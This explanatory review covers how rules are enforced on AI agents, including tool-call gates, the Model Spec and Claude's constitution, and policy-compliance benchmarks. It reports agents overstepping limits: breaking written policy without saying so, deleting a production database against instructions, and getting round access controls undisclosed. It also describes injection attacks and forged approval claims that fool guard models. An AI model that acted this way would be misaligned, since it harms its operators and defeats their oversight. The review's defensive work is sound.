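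In their model, 90% of X-rays are clear enough for the physician to diagnose the patient directly. He has to send the rest to his practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points, multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing the patient immediately after taking it is worth 12γ, while sending it first reduces this to 12γ². No optimal treatment plan therefore includes sending a clear X-ray, so a physician who sends one has broken the rule.

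If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the best thing to do for the patient. A physician who wanted only the fee could have done exactly the same, so he has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". What an audit can establish depends on how the rule is phrased:

| Rule | The log fits no optimal plan for the named purpose | The log fits such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Violation | Unknown |
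| Not for profit | Compliance | Unknown |

These conclusions assume that people plan perfectly. An honest physician who ordered an unnecessary test by mistake would look guilty, and a physician who pursued profit incompetently might look innocent. People also act for several purposes at once. Tschantz and colleagues describe a traveller from Philadelphia who would drive if attending only a meeting in New York or only a lecture in Washington, but has to fly to both because there isn't time to drive. Their method can't satisfactorily determine which flight is for which event.

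Most software avoids the problem by treating a purpose as a label. In an example from Hublet and colleagues, an application reports that it is using Alice's birthday for "advertisement", and the monitor checks whether she consented to that. If the application misreported the purpose, the monitor would check the wrong consent. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) adds a check on whether the stated purpose can still be achieved, which could expose some false labels but can't rule out a second motive.

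It may be better to replace the rule about purpose with one about actions. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that a hospital could forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion before such a referral. Software can enforce either rule, but some patients will wait longer for a referral they need, or not get it at all.

### Language, power and information

Someone who says that software "can't enforce" a rule might be describing any of three problems, and each has a different remedy.

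Sometimes software could enforce a rule but the policy language can't express it, and a richer notation is enough to solve the problem. Cedar can't refer to an agent's earlier calls, for example, but a gate that keeps a history can still enforce rule 2. Basin and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a system must respond to a failure by undoing all its actions in reverse order. No finite-state machine can express this rule, because the list of actions to undo can grow without limit. A monitor with enough memory can still enforce it, provided that it can also prevent failures.

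The monitor can observe everything relevant to the delivery deadline, but no decision it makes can prevent a violation. To enforce the deadline, it needs more power over the system, such as the ability to make the delivery itself. A richer notation doesn't help, because the rule takes one line to write.

For rules about purpose, the monitor lacks information. More memory or control wouldn't reveal why the physician sent the X-ray. Rule 1 can have the same problem if the shop has only the customer's word that the blender is unopened. Adding information can create a weakness, though. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that rules can make finer distinctions when they draw on more of an agent's record, but they then depend on content an attacker can write into it.

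When a rule depends on the meaning of a text, such as whether an email contains personal data, a gate can use a language model to judge. Ray proves that any given information allows a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, and that combining several judges with the same information can't improve on it. Ray tested 23 models on telling 35 attackers' goals from 97 ordinary user tasks. With a threshold meant to miss at most 10% of the attacks, one of the better models missed 1% but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks, partly because the threshold had to be cautious with so few examples. In another test, Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the request. The share of attacks missed at a fixed threshold then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models.

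## What can written instructions say that formal rules cannot, and do models follow them?

A monitor can limit how often the shop's agent waives the return fee, but someone or something still has to judge whether a customer's reason is good. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why rules often depend on this kind of judgement. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly keeps out cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. Hart later called this "open texture".

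Hart gave two reasons why even a careful author can't write a rule that settles every case. Authors can't foresee every situation, and they haven't decided what they want in situations they have never considered. Someone who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet may have no view about electric toy cars until a child turns up with one. Somebody then has to choose between the child's fun and the other visitors' peace.

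The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases can depend on a rule's purpose. In his example, residents want to mount a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but if the ban is meant to protect walkers from traffic, that purpose gives no reason to keep the memorial out.

Writing the ban in a formal language doesn't solve either problem. If a programmer lists the forbidden types as cars and motorcycles, the program will give a definite answer about the toy car, but only by applying the default rule, because nobody has thought about toy cars. A rule in ordinary language leaves the question to whoever applies it, which is an advantage only if they judge well.

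### Putting rule 5 in a prompt

The shop could give its agent rule 5 in this form:

```
Normally charge the return fee. We have it to discourage people from
ordering five sizes and sending four back. Waive it if the customer has
a good reason, such as a death in the family or a mistake of ours. If a
case is unlike any of these, do what seems fair and tell a manager.
```

Cedar could express the first sentence but not the others. The second gives the purpose of the fee, so if a customer missed the deadline for free returns because she broke her wrist, the agent can work out that charging her wouldn't discourage people from over-ordering. The examples show roughly how serious a reason has to be, and the last sentence covers cases the shop didn't foresee.

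In exchange, the shop can no longer find out in advance what it has allowed. A solver can compare two versions of a Cedar policy, but if an administrator deletes "or a mistake of ours" from the prompt, no tool can show her which waivers the agent will now refuse. She can only test it on some complaints, and she would have to repeat the tests if the shop switched models.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

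Companies that develop models have the same problem on a larger scale, because they write rules for millions of conversations they can't foresee. Since 2024, OpenAI has published its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to a written constitution, which can't cover every case in advance and needs interpretation and rulings.

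The Spec's conflict rule is a ranking of instructions, the "chain of command". OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers such as the shop give instructions within them, and users come after developers. The Spec's own rules also have different ranks:

| Kind of rule | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No developer or user | Don't help anyone make a bomb |
| User-level default | A developer or user who says so explicitly | Be truthful and objective |
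| Guideline | Anyone, even by implication | Tone and style |

Under this ranking, a customer can't avoid the return fee by telling the agent to ignore the shop's instructions. But if a user asks the model to insult her for fun, it should usually do so, because her request ranks above the Spec's policy against abuse.

The ranking resembles the priorities in defeasible deontic logic, which a program can apply mechanically. But OpenAI wants models to follow both the letter and the spirit of higher-ranking instructions, so a model has to decide what an instruction means before it can tell whether another one conflicts with it.

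The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement for situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. The additions include a longer discussion of letter and spirit, and a rule that the model shouldn't get round a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level down to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

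The new version warns against reading instructions too freely as well as too literally. If a user asks the model to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as her decision not to send it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help the model little with hard cases. If he is right, that is a serious weakness, because examples near the boundary are the main way to show a reader where a vague rule stops applying.

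In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 for its Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and concedes that this sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It compares the model to a senior professional whose employer trusts them to act on experience without a checklist. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that it also defines terms, ranks priorities and separates strong duties from weak ones.

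Anthropic thinks clear rules work best when mistakes have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm rule would encourage manipulation. By that test, the shop should leave rule 5 to judgement, since a wrong decision costs it one return fee. Rule 2, on manager approval for large refunds, should be a firm rule, because a mistake could cost thousands of dollars and a dishonest customer has a strong incentive to argue with the agent. Even rule 5 could become expensive if customers learned that mentioning a funeral always works.

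Both documents are closer to P3P's declared policies than to Cedar's enforced ones, although the companies that wrote them also train models to follow them. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and writes it mainly for people. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what OpenAI's models do. It says models may fall short because training lags behind the text, because training can't cover every situation, or because a model learns to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then goes wrong in a new setting.

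A company that deploys a model adds its own instructions, usually in a system prompt, which applies to every conversation. For a customer-service agent, these instructions can include a rulebook of several pages.

### Testing agents on a company's rulebook

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) is one of the main tests of whether agents follow such a rulebook. The agent works for an imaginary airline, shop or telephone company, and a simulated customer brings it a request. It has the company's written policy and tools for looking things up and changing records. In some tasks it has to refuse the request, and in others it has to make the correct change (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). The agent passes if it leaves the database in the expected state and tells the customer what it should. In the telephone company's tasks, the customer has to carry out some of the steps, and Barres and Dong found that agents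 did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, ran three models four times on each of the airline's 50 tasks. Cao judged that seven of these tasks turned on a point the policy didn't settle. The models had these success rates:

| Model | All 50 tasks | The 7 unsettled tasks | The other 43 |
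|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 47.5% | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.0% | 35.7% | 40.7% |

A customer who gets a wrong answer isn't helped by the agent being right on other attempts, so the benchmark reports the share of tasks an agent completes on every attempt alongside its average success rate. *PolicyGuard* (2026) found that the newer GPT 5.4 still fell well short of completing all the airline tasks four times out of four. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran gemma-4-26B, a small open model, five times on each task. The share of tasks it completed all five times was about half its average success rate.

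An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by booking the wrong flight by mistake, so Yu and colleagues counted violations directly. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of gemma's calls that changed a record broke the written policy, and in the shop's tasks 30.8% did. A second open model, Llama-3.3-70B, broke the airline's policy in 86.9% of such calls. Typically the agent did what the customer had asked but broke a rule without saying so, and the tool didn't block the call. The figures show what can happen when a cheap model has only a prompt to guide it. Both models are far weaker than the best ones, so a company should not expect these rates from a leading model.

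The airline violation rate also depends on how one reads the clause that requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making changes. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. Billie's ODRL licence was similarly unclear about repeated plays.

Some failures come from the way companies present their rules. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 703 customer-support conversations. Some agents worked from a fixed prompt, while others had software that kept track of the company's procedure and adjusted the prompt during the conversation. With this software, GPT-4o-mini followed policy better than the larger GPT-4o did with a fixed prompt. Both models are old, and a newer one may follow a long rulebook better.

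### When the rulebook has no answer

Cao's seven unsettled tasks show open texture in an ordinary company policy. In two of them, a customer complains and may be due compensation. Under the policy, the agent can offer a certificate after confirming the facts and "changing or cancelling" the reservation. The models usually read this to mean that the customer must first change or cancel something, so they withheld the certificate. The benchmark's expected answer was to offer the certificate, and only one of 24 attempts matched it.

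Two other tasks concern the airline's cheapest tickets, which agents may not modify. An agent can sometimes cancel the booking and make a new one, but the policy doesn't specify whether it may do so to get around the ban. Some agents did it and others refused. Even under OpenAI's new rule against indirect action, an agent would have to decide whether the airline objects to the new itinerary or only to changing the old ticket.

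Two more tasks involve upgrading a cheap ticket to a better cabin and then changing the flight. The policy allows the upgrade, and it allows flight changes for better tickets, but it doesn't specify whether an agent may change the flight straight after upgrading. τ³-bench, a revision of τ²-bench, allows this in one task and rules it out in the other. The revision edited the tasks and left the policy as it was. Cao points out that one extra sentence in the policy would have answered the question for both tasks and any later ones.

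Cao compares these splits to courts that reach opposite conclusions from the same statute. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most cautious of the three, while GPT-5 looked for workarounds most often and lost the most marks on the unsettled tasks. Each model made only 28 attempts at those tasks, too few to be confident about differences between models.

Ambiguity explains only a small part of the failures. With the seven tasks excluded, GPT-5 still failed more than a third of the time. Some of those failures may also be due to the benchmark itself, since τ³-bench revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often an airline's customers would get a wrong answer. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes checking for faulty tasks by having a language model compare each task's expected answer with the written policy.

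Cao also found two gaps in the policy of the benchmark's shop, neither of which affected any result. One left unclear whether a customer could still cancel an order after changing it. The shop's tools reject any further change to a modified order, so no agent could act on the more generous reading. The airline's policy, by contrast, states that "the API does not check" whether a customer is entitled to cancel or to receive compensation, so those decisions depend entirely on how the agent reads the policy.

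### Does a prompt enforce anything?

In a well-known incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, uses this incident to argue that a prompt describes the behaviour someone wants but doesn't enforce it. She calls relying on prompts "Pretty Please" enforcement.

Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, separates how precise a policy is from how firmly a mechanism enforces it. A simple program can enforce a precise rule such as "block these words" every time, but a vague one such as "prevent hateful speech" requires a trained model, which will sometimes be wrong. The mistake, in her view, is to give a language model a precise rule that a program could enforce. People do this because it is easy to put any rule in a prompt, and the result looks like a policy in force. One of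 her examples is a prompt that tells an agent to "never share personal data, always verify claims, and use markdown formatting", with no distinction between a privacy breach and a formatting error.

She gives evidence that models fail even when nobody attacks them. In one study she cites, agents ran into harmless errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of these runs the agent then did something dangerous, such as getting round access controls, and in over half of those cases it never told the user. OpenAI's chain of command requires models to put a system prompt above a user's conflicting request, but another study found that they don't reliably do so.

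Attackers can also get agents to break written rules. A method called FragFuse, which hides a forbidden instruction in pieces in an agent's long-term memory, defeated both the access rules in four agents' prompts and three systems that use language models to guard agents. Baracaldo accepts that training makes a model more reliable, but she regards even a well-trained model as only one layer of protection that needs other safeguards around it.

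One reply from defenders of written instructions is that formal checks can't cover judgement, and Baracaldo agrees. She doesn't object to prompts as guidance, and she accepts imperfect enforcement of policies such as "don't flatter the user" because there is no stricter way to enforce them. By her reasoning, rule 5 can stay in the prompt, but her objection applies to rules 1 and 2, which limit refunds.

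The other reply is that models' compliance is improving. OpenAI tests its models on scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and in March 2026 it reported that newer models complied better. It attributes a small part of the gain to judging older models by newer rules. The improvement is probably real, and today's best models are newer than any in the airline tests, so they may well do better on those tests too.

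A refund limit, though, is better enforced by a program than by a model, even a very good one. An agent that kept to the limit 99.9% of the time would still break it about ten times in 10,000 refunds. Those breaches might not be random, because a customer who found a message that worked could use it again and tell others. A program that compares the amount with 200 dollars gives the same answer however persuasive the message is.

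There is much less evidence about how well agents exercise judgement. τ²-bench scores each task against one expected outcome, and Yu and colleagues counted violations only of clauses they could write as code. Most of the failures they measured were therefore violations of rules that software could have checked. How reliably an agent follows such rules, such as asking for confirmation, might not show how well it recognises a deserving customer.

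Making models more capable won't settle what counts as deserving. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are objectively right or wrong, but that it doesn't determine which trade-offs people want when their values differ. The shop could test how well its agent applies rule 5 by having several managers independently decide the same hundred complaints, then comparing their decisions with the agent's. If the managers disagreed with one another on 20 complaints, no model could match every manager on those 20, and the shop would have to make its rule clearer or accept some inconsistency from both its staff and its agent.

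## How are formal rules enforced on an agent's tool calls?

Since 2025, researchers have built several tool-call gates that can enforce limits like the shop's 200-dollar refund cap. The simplest check only the current call. Others also track what the agent has read or how much of an allowance it has used.

### From proposal to answer

Suppose a customer asks where her parcel is, and the shop's agent decides to email the courier. FORGE, a gate that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, would handle the email like this:

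1. The model generates a call to the email tool, with a recipient and a body. The software that runs the agent passes the call to the gate instead of the mail server.
2. The gate finds the message in which the model proposed the call, and waits until its record of the session is complete up to that point.
3. It collects facts about the call's arguments, the identity behind the request and the earlier events that could have influenced it.
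4. It evaluates the policy on those facts.
5. It blocks the email or passes it to the tool. A denial overrides any permission, and the default rule decides if no rule applies.
6. The agent receives either the tool's result or an explanation of the refusal, and the model chooses its next step.

When the gate in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) refuses a tool call, it returns the reason and adds, "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task." This gives the model a chance to finish the job some other way. A Progent policy can also stop the agent or ask the user what to do.

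Palumbo and colleagues tested such messages on a system of agents that looks up drug risks in a US government database. Without the gate, the agents made 40 queries in 15 runs without first getting approval. With it, FORGE blocked 40 such queries, and all 15 runs still reached the right answer. Each message named the tool to call for approval and instructed the agent to keep asking until it succeeded. This is a fair test of whether agents can follow a procedure, but approval that an agent can get just by asking repeatedly is a weak control.

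A gate can only enforce policy on calls that pass through it. FORGE misses agent code that opens its own network connection. Progent can run as a separate server, which requires no changes to the agent, but it then misses tools built into the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) uses hardware to protect the gate. Its platform, Omega, runs agents at a lower processor privilege level than the component that checks their calls against a declarative policy, so a compromised agent can't tamper with the checker. Omega also logs each action in a form that reveals later alterations.

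### Limits on a single call

A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on the arguments of the call. Suppose the shop wants to enforce rule 3, the ban on sending customer data outside the company, but its agent has to write to couriers. The nearest Progent policy, in slightly simplified notation, might be:

```
forbid send_email
    when { not (to match "^[a-z.]+@(shop|courier)[.]example$") }
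    fallback return "This agent may email only colleagues and couriers."

allow send_email
    when { true }
```

Progent checks prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that no rule allows, so without the second rule the agent could not send any email.

This policy wrongly stops the agent from emailing a customer her own order number, but would still let it send a courier the entire customer list. The gate can search the body of an email for something shaped like a card number, but that kind of search would miss "she's just out of hospital, so ring twice", and the call doesn't include the source of that sentence.

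Progent handles conflicting rules and defaults exactly as Cedar does, and AWS already applies Cedar to agents' tool calls. In the Progent paper, Shi and colleagues nevertheless argue that existing policy languages, including Cedar, don't suit agents' changing behaviour. Progent's new feature is that the policy can change while the agent works.

A language model writes an initial policy for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If a customer asks about order 1187, the initial policy might allow the agent only to read that order. Once the agent has read it and found the courier's name, the model might propose adding the parcel-tracking tool. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver then checks whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies

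*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent automatically applies a change that only removes permissions. The tracking tool adds a permission, so that change needs approval. An attacker who plants text in a web page might persuade the model to propose a payment permission, but that proposal would still need approval. The shop can choose whether a person, a fixed rule or nobody reviews such requests.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) makes the response to a risky call part of each rule. A rule names an event, a condition and an action, such as stopping the agent, asking the user, running a different tool or making the model reconsider. In the paper's example, an agent may send money to the user's family without asking, but must get confirmation before it pays anyone else. If the user regularly pays her son Bob and has just hired another Bob, the agent has to check with her before paying the new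 one.

### Rules about where data came from

Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, covers sequences of calls. FORGE records a graph of events instead of a sequence, with links from each message, tool call and result to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its policies use Datalog, the basis of Rego. Rule 3 could look like this:

```
About(e, c) :- CustomerRecord(e, c).
About(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, f), About(f, c).

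Deny(a) :- ExternalEmail(a, to), About(a, c), not AddressOf(c, to).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event is about a customer if it returned her record, or if it depends on another event that is about her. Because the second line refers to itself, the label follows the data through any number of summaries, notes and messages between agents. The last line blocks an outside email that is about a customer, unless it goes to her address.

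If the default is to allow other emails, the two versions of rule 3 give these results:

| Email | Single-call rule | Origin rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's order number, to Ana | Refused | Allowed |
| Ana's whole order history, to the courier | Allowed | Refused |
| Ana's delivery address, to the courier | Allowed | Refused |
| Ben's order number, to Ben, after the agent has read Ana's record | Refused | Refused |

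The origin rule handles Ana's order number and order history correctly, but it makes two mistakes. It blocks the shop from giving a courier the delivery address, which the courier needs, so the shop would have to write an exception. It also blocks Ben's email, because FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on the whole conversation in its context. Starting a new session for each customer would avoid the second mistake.

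Links between events also let a policy require steps in the right order. Palumbo and colleagues gave a coding agent a rule that it may publish code only if a security scan has covered every recent edit. A scan run before an edit doesn't count, because its result doesn't depend on that edit. In their example, the gate blocks the agent from publishing, so the agent runs the scan, which finds that a new search feature would let attackers tamper with the database. The agent fixes the feature and then publishes it.

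### Permissions that run out

A refund permission may be safe to use once but not twenty times. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, therefore issue a short-lived permission, called a capability, for each action the agent wants to take. A policy for the shop's refunds, based on their banking example, might read:

```
grant refund {
    action: write
    resource: "orders/refunds"
    intent: [settle_return]
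    requires: [get_order]
    ttl: 30s
    budget: 1
    bound_params: [account]
}
```

If the agent meets the conditions, the gate gives it a digitally signed token that permits one refund within 30 seconds. The agent must already hold a valid token for reading orders. Under the `bound_params` line, the gate refuses a refund if the account number comes only from an untrusted source, such as the text of an email. The `intent` line is weaker because it requires the model to state an approved purpose but doesn't verify that the statement is true.

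An agent can pass a token on to a helper. Write *b* for the number of calls left, *e* for the expiry time and *d* for how many more times agents may pass the token on. The helper's token, marked with a prime, must cover the same action and resource and satisfy

*b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

The helper can therefore never do more than the agent that delegated the work, and the chain of helpers has to end.

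AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value with every refusal. After three refusals, the score falls to 0.27 and the gate suspends the agent. This can contain an agent that keeps looking for ways around the rules, but it also makes mistaken refusals more harmful. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal stops the agent from doing so. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 of them to qualify again.

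Limited permissions create a less obvious problem when someone edits them. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, show that giving an agent more permission can stop it from finishing its work. Suppose a manager grants one refund on order 1188 and, further down the list, one on order 1187. She then widens the upper grant to cover either order. The gate charges each refund to the first grant on the list that covers it and hasn't run out:

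| Refunds the agent attempts | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1187, then 1188 | Both allowed | 1188 refused |
| 1188, then 1187 | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| 1187 twice | Second refused | Both allowed |

After the change, refunding order 1187 uses up the only grant that covers order 1188. The manager has blocked a legitimate pair of refunds and allowed a double refund, although she only added a permission.

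The policy language Agenra comes with a checker for policy edits. It tries to prove that every sequence of calls that worked under the old policy still works under the new one. On 51 edits that its developers wrote, it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. An approved edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two keeps every old sequence working, but also lets the agent send the report twice.

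Agenra marks a permission as used before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails. Otherwise, if a mail server failed after accepting a message, the agent could send the message again. The drawback is that the agent also can't retry an email that never went out.

### What the gates block, and what they cost

Most of these systems report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. In 949 further runs, text that the agent reads along the way tries to redirect it to an attacker's goal. In the table, each arrow runs from the result without the gate to the result with it:

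| Gate | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, checking the origin of arguments | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, with the stricter FIDES policy | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81.4% → 78.4% |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points fewer |

The attack rates without a gate differ widely even for GPT-4o, partly because the FORGE agent also had a prompt that kept repeating the user's request. The rows therefore don't show which gate is best. But the two FORGE rows use the same gate with different policies, and their results differ greatly. The FIDES policy, taken from an earlier system, blocks any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text. The other policy allows a call if its important arguments come from a trusted source. With that policy, the agent completes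 nearly twice as many tasks and the gate stops almost as many attacks.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% without hurting its ordinary work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran Progent and found that the agent completed only 68.0% of ordinary tasks, against 81.4% with no gate. They say Progent's generated policies often blocked legitimate tool-call arguments that the model writing the policies hadn't anticipated. Progent competes with their own system, and they ran each condition only once, but a policy that a model writes from a one-line request could easily have this fault.

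A gate can also help an agent complete its tasks. Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and shop rulebooks in τ²-Bench into Datalog and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every agent kept the written rulebook in its prompt. Adding the gate raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. The share of airline tasks that GPT-5.2 completed on all four attempts rose from 34% to 62%, though Gemini did slightly worse with the gate. The gate refused at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline conversations, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those. It typically refused cancellations that the policy didn't allow and bags that the customer hadn't requested.

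The gate probably helps here because the rulebook largely defines the right answer, so a refusal steers the agent towards it. In AgentDojo, the gate has to infer from a short request which actions the user would accept, and tasks fail when it infers too few.

Few of the tests measure false denials directly, but AgentSpec's results give some idea of how common they are. Its rules stopped 333 of the 422 programs that a coding agent tried to run after receiving risky instructions. The researchers inspected the stopped programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. In tests with a household robot, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

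Checking a call takes very little time. FORGE's median delay was under a millisecond with 32 agents running at once, and every AgentCap check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Refusals add more time because the model has to run again. In FORGE's test of an agent that emails summaries of documents, the average run took 5.3 seconds without the gate and up to 11.1 seconds with it.

All of this evidence comes from simulations or small demonstrations, and the researchers generally wrote the policies for the tasks they tested. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao finalized their policies before running any attacks, but they had already read the users' task descriptions. A real shop would have to write its policy before knowing what customers will ask.

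Some models may also need the protection less than others. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues found that a Qwen model with no gate sent a private report without permission in 15 of 20 attacked runs, and that it never did so once a gate was added. No attack on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 succeeded even without a gate, so the tests couldn't show any benefit from adding one. But 18 attacked runs per setting are too few to show that these models don't need a gate.

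### Asking a second model

Some systems use a second language model for judgements about meaning. Wang and colleagues describe GuardAgent as an agent that writes code to check another agent's behaviour against a user's safety rules. Palumbo and colleagues describe ShieldAgent as deriving logical rules from policy documents, then checking some conditions with ordinary code and others with a language model.

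A second model can recognise a health problem in a sentence that contains no medical terms, but it can also make mistakes, as the models in Ray's tests did. Progent's evaluation included three trained detectors of planted instructions, and all three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. A fixed rule avoids both errors when the facts it needs are in the call or the record. Palumbo and colleagues compare FORGE with GuardAgent and ShieldAgent only by their features, so it isn't clear how the three would perform on the same tasks.

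A gate can combine the two approaches. In a FORGE demonstration, a manager's agent asks a man's personal agent whether he is free for a meeting. A fixed rule first confirms that the manager's agent may ask. The personal agent's draft answer mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress about a failed pitch to a client. A language model finds that the draft gives reasons as well as times, so the gate rejects it. The agent then rewrites the answer from the draft alone, without the man's messages, so it cannot look up new details. The final answer lists only when he is free. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverly worded answer could still get past the checking model.

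The shop could handle rule 3 the same way, with a fixed rule for who may receive customer data and a model to judge whether a note to the courier reveals too much.

### Harm through permitted calls

A gate may still allow a refund to a customer who lies about whether a blender was opened. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not protect against a similar case, in which an attacker persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several acceptable ones. The user wanted the agent to make this kind of purchase, so the policy allows it.

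Checks on tool calls also miss what the agent says in its replies. If the shop's agent tells one customer another's address in the chat, it makes no tool call to check. With the argument-checking policy and the repeated prompt, FORGE blocked every harmful call in AgentDojo, and the few attacks that still succeeded used the agent's final answer. A developer can close this gap by treating each reply as a tool call, as the calendar demonstration does, but then usually needs a model to judge the text.

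Gates also don't enforce rules that nobody has encoded. The τ²-Bench rulebooks limit agents to one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues didn't encode that rule in Datalog, and the benchmark doesn't score it. With the gate running, agents made several calls at once in 34% of the airline turns that involved tools, about the same as without the gate.

Most of these systems can ask a person when a policy can't settle a case. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy changes in AgentDojo added permissions and so needed approval. Requests can still add up, because one task can involve several changes and a busy shop handles many tasks. No attack succeeded when someone reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, compared with 1.0% when Progent approved everything automatically. A manager who clicks "approve" without reading would leave the shop with roughly the same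 risk as automatic approval, while still losing time to every request.

Stricter approvals interrupt people more often. In Agenra, an approval covers one exact call and expires once used. The manager has to approve a report again if the agent corrects a typo in it after she has approved it, or if the agent generates an identical report from scratch. Tying each approval to an exact call stops an agent from getting approval for one text and sending another. The shop could instead let one approval cover a batch of refunds, but then the manager would be approving refunds she hadn't seen.

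## Can written rules be translated reliably into formal ones?

Every policy language so far has needed people to write the policies, and that work often went badly. P3P administrators chose the wrong terms, AWS customers attached the "AdministratorAccess" policy instead of writing narrower ones, and compliance software needed a specialist to turn each regulation into logic. A language model can now write the policies for almost nothing. Yu and colleagues translated an airline's rulebook with 40 calls to a small open model on their own hardware, and doing the same with a leading commercial model cost them $1.02.

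Even when policies are easy to write, they have to be correct. A program can easily check that a policy is valid, with proper syntax and names that exist, but a valid policy can still be wrong. For example, AWS's sample policy for John is valid but stops him just short of his 500-dollar limit.

### From a rulebook to a gate

The compiler that Yu and colleagues built, NOMOS, turns a written policy into a tool-call gate in four steps:

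1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition and to the tools that the condition should block. It has to choose the condition from a fixed list, with entries such as "the cabin is basic economy". It goes through the document five times.
3. A program checks each candidate rule against the tools' published formats, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps those that most of the five runs produced.
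4. The program saves the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a ban on the flight-changing tool for any basic economy booking. The finished gate makes no model calls. It relies only on tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent can't get past it by claiming the customer agreed.

A person still has to do some of the work, writing the list of conditions and the code that tests each one. The three companies in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, required 34 conditions in all.

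The checks in step 3 only compare names and fields, but the model's output needed them. They found structural defects in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the benchmark's shop:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | No tool may run until the agent has identified the customer, including the tools that identify her | 0 | 4 |
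| The rule demands confirmation for a lookup | The customer must say yes before the agent checks a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads a field that the tool lacks | An insurance condition on the tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing can ever satisfy the rule | A login requirement at an airline with no login tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | A compensation rule on all tools | 11 | 2 |

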